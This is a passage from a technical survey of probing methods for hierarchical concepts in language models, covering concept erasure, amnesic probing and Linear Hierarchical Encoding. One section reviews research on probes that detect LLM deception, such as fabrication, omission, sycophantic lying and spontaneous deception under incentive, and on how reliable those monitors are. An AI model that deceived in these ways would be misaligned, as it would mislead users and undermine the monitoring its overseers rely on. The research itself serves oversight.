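After the projection, w·h′ is zero for every input, so the old probe always gives the same answer. This follows from the formula, whatever the model represents. To learn about the model, the researcher trains a new probe on the projected states and measures how well it does.

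### Control tasks

A probe can score well by learning labels word by word, even if the model does not group the words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same type of probe on those labels. They then subtracted its accuracy from that of the probe trained on the real labels and called the difference selectivity.

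They tested this on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The hidden layer added only 0.1 points on the real labels but more than 21 on the random ones, so the second probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

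*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. A hidden state that clearly identifies the word makes any word-by-word labelling easy to learn. The paper's own method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way.

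Control tasks are most useful for the child probes in a hierarchy. A probe for "dog" is usually tested on the same word in new sentences, so it could succeed by memorising the word. The control adds little for a parent probe tested on children absent from training, because their random labels can't be predicted and control accuracy has to be at chance.

### Projecting "animal" out of dog, cat and horse

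In the toy example, the animal direction learned from "dog" and "cat" is w = p + (e1 + e2)/2. Projecting out w has the following effect.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| dog | p + e1 | (e1 − e2)/2 |
| cat | p + e2 | −(e1 − e2)/2 |
| horse (unseen) | p + e3 | p/3 + e3 − (e1 + e2)/3 |
| car | e4 | e4 |

"Dog" and "cat" lose the shared part p completely but remain easy to tell apart because they are at opposite points. "Horse" keeps a third of p because it was not used to choose w. An erasure fitted on some children is therefore incomplete for the others. With n training children, an unseen child keeps 1/(n + 1) of p, which is about 3% when n is 30.

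The erasure has not fully worked for the training words either. "Car" still contains e4, and "dog" and "cat" don't, so a new probe can separate the animals from the car by checking for e4.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed such leftovers by repeating the projection. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier beats always guessing the most common label. In the toy example, the second round removes e4. "Car" is then at zero, halfway between "dog" and "cat", so no straight boundary can put the two animals on one side and the car on the other.

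A curved boundary can still separate the animals from the car, because both animals are some distance from zero and the car is not. Ravfogel and colleagues found the same thing with real word embeddings. After they ran 35 rounds of INLP on words with a male or female association, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network trained on the same erased vectors reached 85.0%.

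INLP can also remove too much. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, tested a probe under conditions that favoured it as far as possible, and the probe still put some weight on features other than the concept. Projecting out such a probe damages those features as well. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) shows that an invertible change of coordinates, which preserves all the information, can change the number of rounds INLP needs from one to two. The number of rounds is therefore not a measure of how many dimensions a concept occupies, and if "animal" takes more rounds than "dog", that does not show that it occupies more dimensions.

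### LEACE and equal means

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proves that a concept is linearly erased if and only if all its classes have the same mean. Linearly erased means that no linear probe can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the logistic loss. Equal means are enough because a linear probe's average score over a class is its score at the class mean. If "animal" and "non-animal" have the same mean, the probe gives both the same average score.

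LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. For a yes-or-no label its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ,

where δ is the difference between the two class means, μ is the mean of all the hidden states and Σ is their covariance. It removes one direction for a yes-or-no label, and at most k − 1 for k classes. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag.

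The guarantee covers only linear probes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an experiment that applied LEACE at layer 9 of DINOv2, an image model, to hide whether a picture's background was land or water, while the model continued to train. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A new linear probe scored 0.59 at layer 9, but a nonlinear one stayed above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. A language model that stays fixed during probing cannot adapt to the erasure through training, but its later layers could still convert the remaining nonlinear information into a form that linear probes can read.

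The guarantee also applies only to the data used for fitting. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that on new data, the squared difference between class means that remains after erasure scales with d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of examples. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions, and the worked design in the previous section had 2,400 hidden states from only 120 different words. An erasure fitted on those states would probably leave "animal" partly readable in new words.

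### Amnesic probing

Erasure can test whether a model uses a property, as well as whether a new probe can read it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from BERT's hidden states with INLP, passed the altered states to the rest of the model, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. Yet when the researchers removed that information from the last hidden layer, word prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. Removing coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut it to 62%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the effect of removal. The model apparently did not use the phrase boundary information in the last hidden layer, though earlier layers may already have used it.

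Any large change to a hidden state can hurt a model's performance, so Elazar and colleagues added two controls. In one, they removed the same number of random directions. In the other, they gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer to see whether the missing property accounted for the drop in performance.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) later corrected the method and repeated three of the experiments. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly, which was 94.1% before any erasure.

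| Property removed | INLP | Random directions, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random directions, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

In two of the three cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the ones INLP chose. To remove grammatical roles, INLP made 779 projections on hidden states of only 768 numbers, which left almost no information of any kind. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than the random control. So BERT does use parts of speech, but removing the coarse ones causes a drop of only about 4 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues found.

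The removal method can also change which layer shows the largest effect. Belrose and colleagues found that removing part-of-speech information from BERT had the largest effect at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. They also erased this information at every layer in turn, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, so that later layers could not recompute it. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69.

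For a hierarchy, the natural test compares how erasing a concept affects two predictions. If a model represents "animal" separately from "dog", erasing "animal" should make the model worse at completing "A dog is a kind of" and do much less harm to its prediction that dogs bark. Erasing what distinguishes dogs from other animals should have the reverse effect.

### Four possible outcomes of erasing and retraining

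Erasing each concept in turn and retraining the probe for the other gives four possible outcomes. In the table, "lost" means that a new linear probe does no better than chance, though a nonlinear probe might still succeed.

| Parent after erasing the child | Child after erasing the parent | Reading it permits | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Readable | A probe can read each concept without the directions removed for the other | A parent that is only an average gives the same result, and so can an incomplete erasure |
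| Readable | Lost | The children differ only along the parent's directions, for example in how typical an animal each one is | The erasure removed too much, or the child had too few examples to train a new probe |
| Lost | Readable | The parent probe relied on differences between the children | The child's negatives included non-animals, so erasing the child removed part of the parent |
| Lost | Lost | The two concepts share directions that linear methods cannot separate | The two labels nearly coincided in the data, or the erasure damaged everything |

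The toy example shows that the first outcome does not prove separate representation. On the average account there is no p, and the learned animal direction is (e1 + e2)/2. Projecting it out leaves "dog" and "cat" at plus and minus (e1 − e2)/2, the same positions as on the shared-part account. Erasing the child difference e1 − e2 merges "dog" and "cat" into a single point, which a probe can still distinguish from "car" on either account. Only the results for the unseen "horse" can distinguish the two accounts, so researchers need to repeat the unseen-child test after the erasure.

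Correlated labels are a problem for every hierarchy, because every member of a child category also belongs to the parent category, as every fish is an animal. Suppose LEACE erases "animal" from a training set whose animals are half fish and half mammals. The animals now have the same mean as the non-animals. If the fish and mammal means still differ, they must lie at equal distances on opposite sides of the shared mean. A linear probe can still separate fish from non-animals, or mammals from non-animals, but no single linear probe can separate both groups from non-animals.

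He and colleagues proved a general version of this for any two associated yes-or-no labels that occur in all four combinations. Erasing one label across the whole dataset must either destroy the linear signal for the other or leave the erased label readable within groups. They tested LEACE on 85 pairs of facial attributes in four image models, and the erased attribute remained readable within groups in all four. For "animal", this means that a complete erasure has to be tested with one probe for all the children together, since a probe that picks out only the fish detects the child concept.

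Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalises the means within each group. It is suited to erasing a child concept because it can remove the difference between fish and other animals without moving animals as a whole closer to non-animals.

### Testing deception probes on unseen kinds of deception

Deception is a general concept with specific forms, such as inventing a fact, leaving one out, or agreeing with a user's mistake. AI developers would like a probe that detects every form of deception by a model, including forms that nobody thought of when training the probe. They can use the unseen-child test, with deception as the parent, to investigate whether such a probe is possible.

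Some of the best scores come from tests that are too easy. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one subject (geography, science or history) and tested it on lies about another, using the small model Qwen2.5 1.5B. AUROC was 1.000 in all six combinations. But the lies were all of the same kind and followed the same template, which the paper acknowledges the probe may have learned to recognise.

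Ying and colleagues varied the kind. They used Llama 3.3 70B and statements that were true or false by definition, as a matter of fact, by logic, within a work of fiction, or ethically. They added two sorts of lying. In sycophantic lying, the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In what they call expectation-inverted lying, the prompt asks for false statements, so a true one counts as the lie. (That label is debatable, since the model is then saying something true.)

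Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four, but they did little better than guessing on both kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. A probe trained on all the kinds at once worked on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general direction exists.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because training included every kind. On the average account in the toy example, the direction e1 + e2 + e3 scores 1 on "dog", "cat" and "horse", though the three have nothing in common. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on every task except the one they tested. Performance dropped substantially on every held-out task.

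Ying and colleagues also ran the erase-and-retrain test. They used INLP to remove the directions shared by all kinds of truth, and then those shared by groups of kinds. Each kind still had directions that worked on its own examples but were close to useless on the rest. When they used LEACE to erase just one kind, probes for the remaining kinds still worked perfectly on their own examples but stopped transferring to some of the others. This suggests that different groups of kinds share different parts, like the animals in the first section that overlapped only in pairs.

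Some of the separation comes from training a model to be an assistant. Truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the version of Llama 70B without that training and 0.62 in the chat version. When the researchers steered a smaller Llama model on factual questions, most of the specific directions slightly improved its preference for correct answers, while the general one slightly worsened it. However, factual questions favour the directions learned from facts.

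*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gives better evidence for a shared component. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B was instructed to deceive. In the other, it had only an incentive to deceive, and another language model judged whether it did. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception, and a probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.918 on spontaneous deception. The directions for the two kinds of deception had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Two vectors would have a cosine of 0.5 if each consisted of a shared part and an equally long part of its own.

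A probe for deception in general transferred from instructed to spontaneous cases better than a probe for its specific forms. Luikham trained the specific probe to sort responses into fabrication, omission and honesty, and it recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The general probe's training data also included both forms, so the experiment shows transfer to a new setting but not whether a probe trained only on fabrication would detect omission.

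Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested more widely, using ten deception datasets and Gemma 2 9B. They trained each probe on simple factual statements that followed either an honest or a dishonest instruction, and varied the wording of the instructions. The standard wording gave a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative gave 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific wording for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, though this figure is inflated because they chose each wording by its score on the test data. Probes trained directly on each dataset did much better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Matching a probe to a named type of deception, such as lying under pressure, therefore recovers only part of the information that a linear probe can detect.

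The choice of layer and the threshold for raising an alarm can both distort comparisons of this sort. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes got nearly everything backwards in layers 4 to 10 and worked only in the middle layers. A researcher who chose the layer by its score on familiar examples could easily pick one where the probe fails to generalise. *Did you lie?* (2026) repeated a 2025 evaluation in which linear probes had caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. After correcting an error in how the released code set the threshold, it found that they caught 73.2%.

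The results fit several overlapping representations better than a single general one. Many kinds of deception share something that a linear probe can detect, but sycophantic lying in chat models shares little of it. The case for a general representation would be much stronger if a probe trained on every other kind of deception could also detect sycophantic lying.

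## Mapping a child's representation to its parent's

A probe for "animal" must be trained on labelled animals and can't then detect "country". Sakata and colleagues' method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding (LHE), instead estimates one rule that maps many children to their parents, such as "Tokyo" to "Japan" and "Cairo" to "Egypt". It then runs the rule backwards to get a direction for each parent. Unlike Park and colleagues' method, LHE works at intermediate layers and on names of any length.

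### Linear relational embeddings and linear relational concepts

The idea dates from about 2001, when Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton represented a relation as a matrix that turns one concept's vector into another's. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues looked for such matrices inside language models, including GPT-J, an open model from 2021.

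When GPT-J reads "Miles Davis plays the", its layers turn the hidden state s for the end of the name into a late hidden state o, from which it predicts "trumpet". This computation, o = F(s), is nonlinear, but close to any one example s₀ a linear formula approximates it:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀).

J is the Jacobian, a matrix that shows how much each number in o changes when each number in s increases slightly. Researchers can calculate it from the model without training anything. Hernandez and colleagues averaged J over eight examples of a relation to get a matrix W, and averaged F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ to get a constant vector b. The result is a *linear relational embedding*, o ≈ Ws + b.

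For 48% of the 47 relations tested, this formula predicted the same next token as the full model for most subjects, but it failed badly for others. For example, GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time. A model can therefore name a parent correctly even when a linear map fails to find it.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the formula to work back from the hidden state for "France" to a direction in the hidden states of cities, which they called a *linear relational concept*. A city's state should score high on this direction if the city is in France. They also averaged over all the tokens of the object's name and took its state from a layer before the last, which helped with long names. On Llama 2 7B, the directions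 identified the right object 81% of the time, compared with 73% for a support vector machine (SVM), a standard linear classifier, and 70% for plain averages of the subjects' states.

One result is still unexplained. Estimating W from a single example gave a poor direction for "France" when the example was a French city, and a much better one when it was a city in another country. Across all relations, accuracy was 31% when the example shared the concept's object and 69% when it did not.

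### Linear Hierarchical Encoding step by step

LHE applies this method to hierarchies, with a separate map for each domain and each step up the tree. For example, the step from Tokyo to Japan has a different map from the step from Japan to Eastern Asia.

1. Run prompts in which the model has to give a child's parent. Record the child's hidden state s at the last token of its name, at an earlier layer, and the parent's state o at a later layer, averaged over the tokens of its name. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 12 and 21 of 32.
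2. Average the Jacobians over eight examples to get W, and calculate b in the same way as before.
3. Invert the map approximately, using a low-rank pseudo-inverse W†.
4. For each parent c, average W†(o − b) over examples with that parent and scale the result to length 1. This is the parent direction v_c.
5. To decode a child's parent, choose the c for which v_c·s is largest.
6. To steer the model from parent c to parent c′, add a multiple of v_c′ − v_c to the child's hidden state at every layer.

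Any matrix can be split into separate channels, each of which maps one direction of the child's state to one direction of the parent's, with a strength called a singular value. The pseudo-inverse in step 3 reverses these channels by dividing by their strengths. Dividing by a strength of 0.001 would multiply any error by 1,000, so the method reverses only the k strongest channels, where k is the rank, and drops the rest.

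A short calculation shows what kind of direction comes out. If o ≈ Ws + b, then

W†(o − b) ≈ W†Ws = Ps,

where P keeps the part of s that enters the k strongest channels and removes everything else. To the extent that the linear formula holds, LHE's direction for "Japan" is therefore the average hidden state of Japanese places with the parts that hardly affect the answer removed. This makes it a close relative of plain averaging.

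### The test on new branches

Sakata and colleagues applied LHE to Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B. The five domains were places, people grouped by occupation, organisations, organisms and research topics. They tested on branches held out of training, such as Asia and Africa for places, and used only facts that each model had learned.

The split tests the map on a new branch, but it does not test whether LHE could discover a parent that nobody had labelled. To get a direction for "Japan", LHE needs the hidden state of "Japan" from correctly labelled pairs. Chanin and colleagues state the same limit for their own directions, each of which requires at least one labelled example.

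The table gives averages over the five domains. Decoding is the share of children assigned to the right parent. Steering is the share of edits after which the model gave the new parent a higher probability than the old one.

| Model | Decoding | Decoding, shuffled parents | Steering | Steering, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.84 | 0.018 | 0.57 | 0.0034 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.007 | 0.56 | 0.0014 |
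| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.007 | 0.47 | 0.0012 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.016 | 0.35 | 0.0136 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, an SVM scored 0.55 for decoding and 0.35 for steering, and plain averaging scored 0.40 and 0.16. LHE did much better than averaging, even though the two methods differ mainly in which parts of the hidden state they keep. Much of what the hidden states for places in the same country have in common apparently has little to do with how the model answers questions about countries.

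The shuffled control is less informative than it looks. Sakata and colleagues gave every test child a wrong parent from the same relation and checked how often LHE's answer matched it, without refitting the map or the parent directions. If LHE gives the right parent for 75% of children, it can match the wrong labels for at most 25%, and it will usually match far fewer because there are many wrong parents. High scores on the correct labels therefore almost guarantee low scores on the shuffled ones. A control like Hewitt and Liang's, with the map and the directions refitted, would be more informative.

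The random-direction control is more useful because it shows that an edit of the same size in an arbitrary direction almost never produces the target parent, so LHE's edits do more than disrupt the model. But in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly orthogonal to any direction the model uses, so this control is a weak baseline compared with the SVM and the averages.

The edits are also imprecise. Sakata and colleagues applied each edit to a child of a third parent, for instance using a Japan-to-France edit on a city in Egypt. In Llama 3.1 8B, 21% of answers that had been right became wrong, compared with 19% for the SVM and 6% for averaging. The success criterion is also lenient, because the new parent only has to rank above the old one. In a related test that ranked all the answer choices, the target came first in 31% of cases after the edit, up from 1% before.

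They also trained a small nonlinear network to predict the parent's state from the child's, and it decoded only 34% of parents. This doesn't show that the relation is linear, because the network was trained on a limited set of examples, whereas W comes from the derivatives of a model that already encodes the answers.

### When decoding works and steering doesn't

LHE decodes parents about equally well in Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, but steering is much less successful in Qwen3 14B, especially for organisms. Research topics show a large gap between decoding and steering in several models. In Llama 3.2 3B, LHE decoded 66% of research topics' parents, but steering succeeded for only 17%.

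The measurement may be part of the problem for research topics. When a parent's name has several tokens, Sakata and colleagues use the probability of the least likely token, so one improbable token can make an edit fail, whereas decoding doesn't require every token to be probable.

The prompt has a larger effect. In the main experiments, the model chose the parent from a list of options. In a variant, it completed plain sentences of the form "X is a" or "X is part of". These are the averages over the five domains for Llama 3.1 8B:

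| Method | Decoding, list of options | Steering, list of options | Decoding, plain sentences | Steering, plain sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHE | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| SVM | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Averaging | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With plain sentences, LHE's decoding score hardly changed, but its steering score rose from 0.56 to 0.80. Averaging's steering score also rose a lot, to 0.55, which is about what LHE scored with the list of options. In Qwen3 8B, LHE's steering score rose from 0.47 to 0.72. A low steering score with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use the parent direction.

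Steering also depends on which layers are edited. Llama 3.1 8B's steering score was 0.56 when Sakata and colleagues edited every layer and 0.40 when they edited only layers 1–10. Editing only layers 12–21 gave 0.04, even though LHE had calculated its directions from states at layer 12. This is probably because, as they also suggest, the relevant information has already moved from the child's name to later tokens by layer 12. If so, the direction can still be read there partly because it is left over from earlier processing. This resembles the amnesic probing result in which BERT's last hidden layer held phrase boundaries that it no longer needed.

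Training a model to be an assistant widens the gap a little. In the chat versions of the two Llama models, decoding fell by 0.04–0.05 and steering by 0.07–0.10.

### Rank, subspaces and the shape of the hierarchy

Sakata and colleagues varied the number of channels in the pseudo-inverse and found that decoding and steering both worked best with about 150–250. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the useful part of the map occupies about 5% of them. The method loses distinctions between parents with fewer channels, and weak channels add noise with many more.

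Each parent still has a single direction, and all the parents at that step of the tree share the 150–250 channels, so "animal" alone doesn't take up 150 dimensions. The range may not be specific to hierarchies. Chanin and colleagues found a peak near rank 200 in Llama 2 7B using many kinds of facts, most of which had nothing to do with parent and child concepts.

Sakata and colleagues tested whether domains share these channels by estimating a map in one domain and using it in another. Decoding often still worked fairly well, but steering succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. The child-side directions of the maps also overlapped less between domains than within them. Sakata and colleagues conclude that the directions affecting the model's output lie in largely separate subspaces, one for each domain.

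Another of their experiments, which used a single map estimated from examples of all five domains, gives this conclusion less support. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering fell from 0.56 to 0.36, as expected if the subspaces are separate. In the other three models it barely changed (from 0.57 to 0.53, 0.47 to 0.48 and 0.35 to 0.31). The two results may be compatible, because a map estimated from several domains could contain the channels for all of them. But then the poor transfer from one domain to another may only mean that an average over a few places misses the channels needed for organisms.

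Although the subspaces differ, the parents might still be arranged similarly within them. Sakata and colleagues can't compare the arrangements point by point, because no organism corresponds to Japan. They instead use persistent homology, which describes the overall shape of a set of points. A ball grows around each point. As the balls touch, separate groups merge, and loops form and later fill in. The method records the size of the balls at each of these events. Two sets of points have a similar shape if their records are similar, wherever the points lie.

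In Llama 3.1 8B, the average distance was 1.88 between the records of two hierarchical domains and 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a comparison set. The comparison sets were random vectors and nouns from four collections of text, such as film reviews.

These numbers are a poor test of whether the shared shape is hierarchical. The domains' points were parent directions, which LHE had already filtered, averaged and scaled to length 1, while the nouns' hidden states came straight from the model. The processing alone could make the domains look alike. A fairer comparison would apply the same steps to a non-hierarchical relation, such as country and capital. Persistent homology also does not take into account which point is the parent of which, so two domains could match in shape even if the parents and children in one were scrambled.

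### Moving Tiberias from Israel to Morocco

If a model stores places as a hierarchy, changing a city's country should sometimes change its region and continent too. Sakata and colleagues tested this by editing only the country. In one example, they subtracted the direction for Israel from the hidden state for Tiberias and added the direction for Morocco. When they then asked three separate questions about Tiberias, the model ranked Morocco above Israel, Northern Africa above Western Asia, and Africa above Asia, even though the edit used no region or continent directions.

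Other edits should not change the higher levels. Moving Bukit Panjang from Singapore to the Philippines changes its country but not its region or continent, and after this edit the model's output was still "Southeast Asia" and "Asia". The table shows how often the edits had the right effect in Llama 3.1 8B.

| What the edit should change | Country | Region | Continent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.42 changed | 0.85 kept | 0.85 kept |
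| Country and region | 0.32 changed | 0.55 changed | 0.85 kept |
| Country, region and continent | 0.30 changed | 0.56 changed | 0.63 changed |

The scores for keeping an ancestor need a comparison, because an edit that has no effect also keeps every ancestor. For places, plain averaging scored slightly higher than LHE on every test of keeping an ancestor, but much lower on every test of making a change. LHE's advantage is that it made more changes while keeping nearly as much. Across all five domains, LHE made 35% of the required changes in Llama 3.1 8B. In 83% of the failures, the model's top answer after the edit was still the original one.

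More surprisingly, the bottom row shows that the continent changed about twice as often as the country, even though Sakata and colleagues had tried to edit only the country. The difference was much larger for people. When the edit should have changed both the specific occupation and its broader group, the occupation changed in 4% of cases and the group in 71%. For example, an edit from baseball player to physicist would often make the model prefer "scientist" to "athlete" while it still preferred "baseball player" to "physicist". This test included only 28 people, but organisations showed the same pattern, at 17% and 78%.

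The edit seems to change several levels at once. If the model worked out the continent from the country, the continent should rarely change without the country changing first. A simultaneous change makes sense if the state for a Moroccan city contains a component for Africa as well as one for Morocco, because the direction for Morocco would then include both. Subtracting the direction for Israel and adding the one for Morocco would also replace Asia with Africa. In an edit from Singapore to the Philippines, the components for Asia would cancel out.

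Sakata and colleagues do not claim that the edits rewrite the whole tree for a city, or that the change passes from one level to the next. Each score covers only one level, so the table does not show how often the same city changed correctly at all three.

### Parent directions without a shared parent part

The Tiberias result fits the shared-part account well, but it would also fit the average account. The toy example from the first section shows why. On the average account, the animals have nothing in common:

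dog = e1, cat = e2, horse = e3, car = e4, bus = e5.

Suppose the model's later layers turn each of the three animals into the same state a, from which it answers "animal", and each vehicle into a state v orthogonal to a. The map is then

W = a(e1 + e2 + e3)ᵀ + v(e4 + e5)ᵀ.

Running the map backwards from a gives the direction (e1 + e2 + e3)/√3. On the shared-part account, all animals contain p and all vehicles contain q, so the later layers only need W = apᵀ + vqᵀ, and the direction for "animal" is p.

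| Score on LHE's animal direction | dog | cat | horse | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-part account | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average account | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

Decoding is perfect under both accounts. Steering also works under both, since moving "car" far enough along the animal direction and away from the vehicle direction makes the model answer "animal". Both maps have two channels, so a low rank does not distinguish the accounts either.

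Even the unseen-child test fails to distinguish the accounts here. It works for a plain average of "dog" and "cat" because that average scores 0 on "horse" when the animals share nothing. LHE's direction scores 0.58 in the same case, even if the researcher estimated W using only dogs and cats. In this example the later layers are exactly linear, so their Jacobian is the same everywhere and includes what the model does with horses. Real models are only roughly linear, but LHE still gets much of its information from the later layers.

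The same reasoning applies to Tiberias. On the average account, the direction for Morocco is a combination of Moroccan cities. When the question is about continents, the later layers turn each city into "Africa", so adding the direction makes "Africa" more likely. The city's state would not need a separate part for Africa.

LHE establishes that, for many children, one linear map approximates how the model gets from child to parent, and that the same map often works in new branches. The steering results also show that the directions affect the answer. For the parent to have a separate representation, the children's own states must also share a common part that the model uses across them. Otherwise, the parent might exist only in the later state, after the model has been prompted for it.

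Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, also give a reason for caution about the relation. They tested linear maps for many relations, each on the subjects of all the others. Maps for the typical gender of an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were almost interchangeable, each scoring around 0.65 on the others' subjects. They conclude that such maps extract a broad property, such as gender or country, instead of applying a specific relation. If so, a map from Tokyo to Japan may pick out the country associated with any name, whether of a dish or a city, and may contain nothing specific to "part of".

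Sakata and colleagues also note that their results do not cover concepts with more than one parent, and that a good linear approximation does not show that the model's mechanism is linear throughout.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a child's hidden state already contains the answer before a prompt asks for it. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) used the neutral prompt "{} is known for", filling the gap with the name of a person, country or other entity. From the Jacobians for this prompt, they estimated which words the entity's hidden state made the model likely to produce. They then checked how highly the model's answer to a specific question, such as a country's capital, ranked among those words. Across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B, how highly the answer ranked correlated at 0.74 with how well a linear relational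 embedding worked. Linear maps seem to succeed largely when the entity's state already makes the answer prominent.

If the same is true of parents, a good LHE score would usually mean that the parent is present in the child's state. But one of the main exceptions was a parent relation, landmarks to continents, where the map matched the model 24 percentage points more often than the neutral prompt predicted. Rohweder and colleagues attribute this to the small number of possible answers, since a map that only has to choose among a few continents can succeed even when the right one isn't prominent. Any hierarchy has few parents at the top, so high decoding scores there are weaker evidence than the same scores lower down.

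## Probing relation, distance and depth in a hierarchy

LHE needs a separate map for each step up a tree, while other probes cover a whole tree at once. These probes estimate how many steps separate two concepts, how far down the tree a concept lies, or whether one concept is above another, rather than detecting a single concept such as "animal".

### Three formulas and a six-word tree

Take a tree with "animal" at the top, "mammal" and "bird" below it, "dog" and "cat" below "mammal", and "robin" below "bird". Suppose that each word has one part of its own and also contains the parts of every word above it, as on the shared-part account. With a, m, b, d, c and r orthonormal,

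animal = a, mammal = a + m, bird = a + b,

dog = a + m + d, cat = a + m + c, robin = a + b + r.

A *distance probe* multiplies the difference between two words' vectors by a matrix B and measures the length of the result, ‖B(x − y)‖. Researchers fit B so that this length, or its square, matches the number of links between the two words in the tree. In the example, the square matches without fitting. The difference d − c has squared length 2, and the path from "dog" to "cat" through "mammal" has two links. Unsquared lengths cannot reproduce most trees exactly. If three children each lie at distance 1 from their parent, two of them are 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of it, and three points can't all be opposite one another.

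A *depth probe* estimates how many links separate a concept from the top of the hierarchy. The simplest kind uses a direction w and computes w·x plus a constant. With w = m + b + d + c + r and no constant, "animal" scores 0, "mammal" 1 and "dog" 2. Some researchers use the squared length ‖Bx‖² instead.

A *bilinear relation probe* is the score xᵀWy that Cao and colleagues use for word pairs. For a fixed x, it is a linear probe on y with weights Wᵀx, so it tests whether the parents of "dog" lie on one side of a flat boundary, which can differ for "robin". In the example, x·y counts the parts that x and y share. Subtracting the number of parts in y gives 0 if x contains all of y's parts and a negative number otherwise. The matrix W = I − a(a + m + b + d + c + r)ᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, does this calculation.

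| x, y | ‖x − y‖² | xᵀWy |
|---|---|---|
| dog, mammal | 1 | 0 |
| mammal, dog | 1 | −1 |
| dog, animal | 2 | 0 |
| dog, cat | 2 | −1 |
| dog, robin | 4 | −2 |

The distance between two words is the same in either direction, so it can't show which word is the parent. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points this out for the original distance probe, which Hewitt and Manning built in 2019 to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. The distances show which words are linked, but a separate depth probe is needed to show which one is higher in the tree.

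### Correct distances without a separate parent

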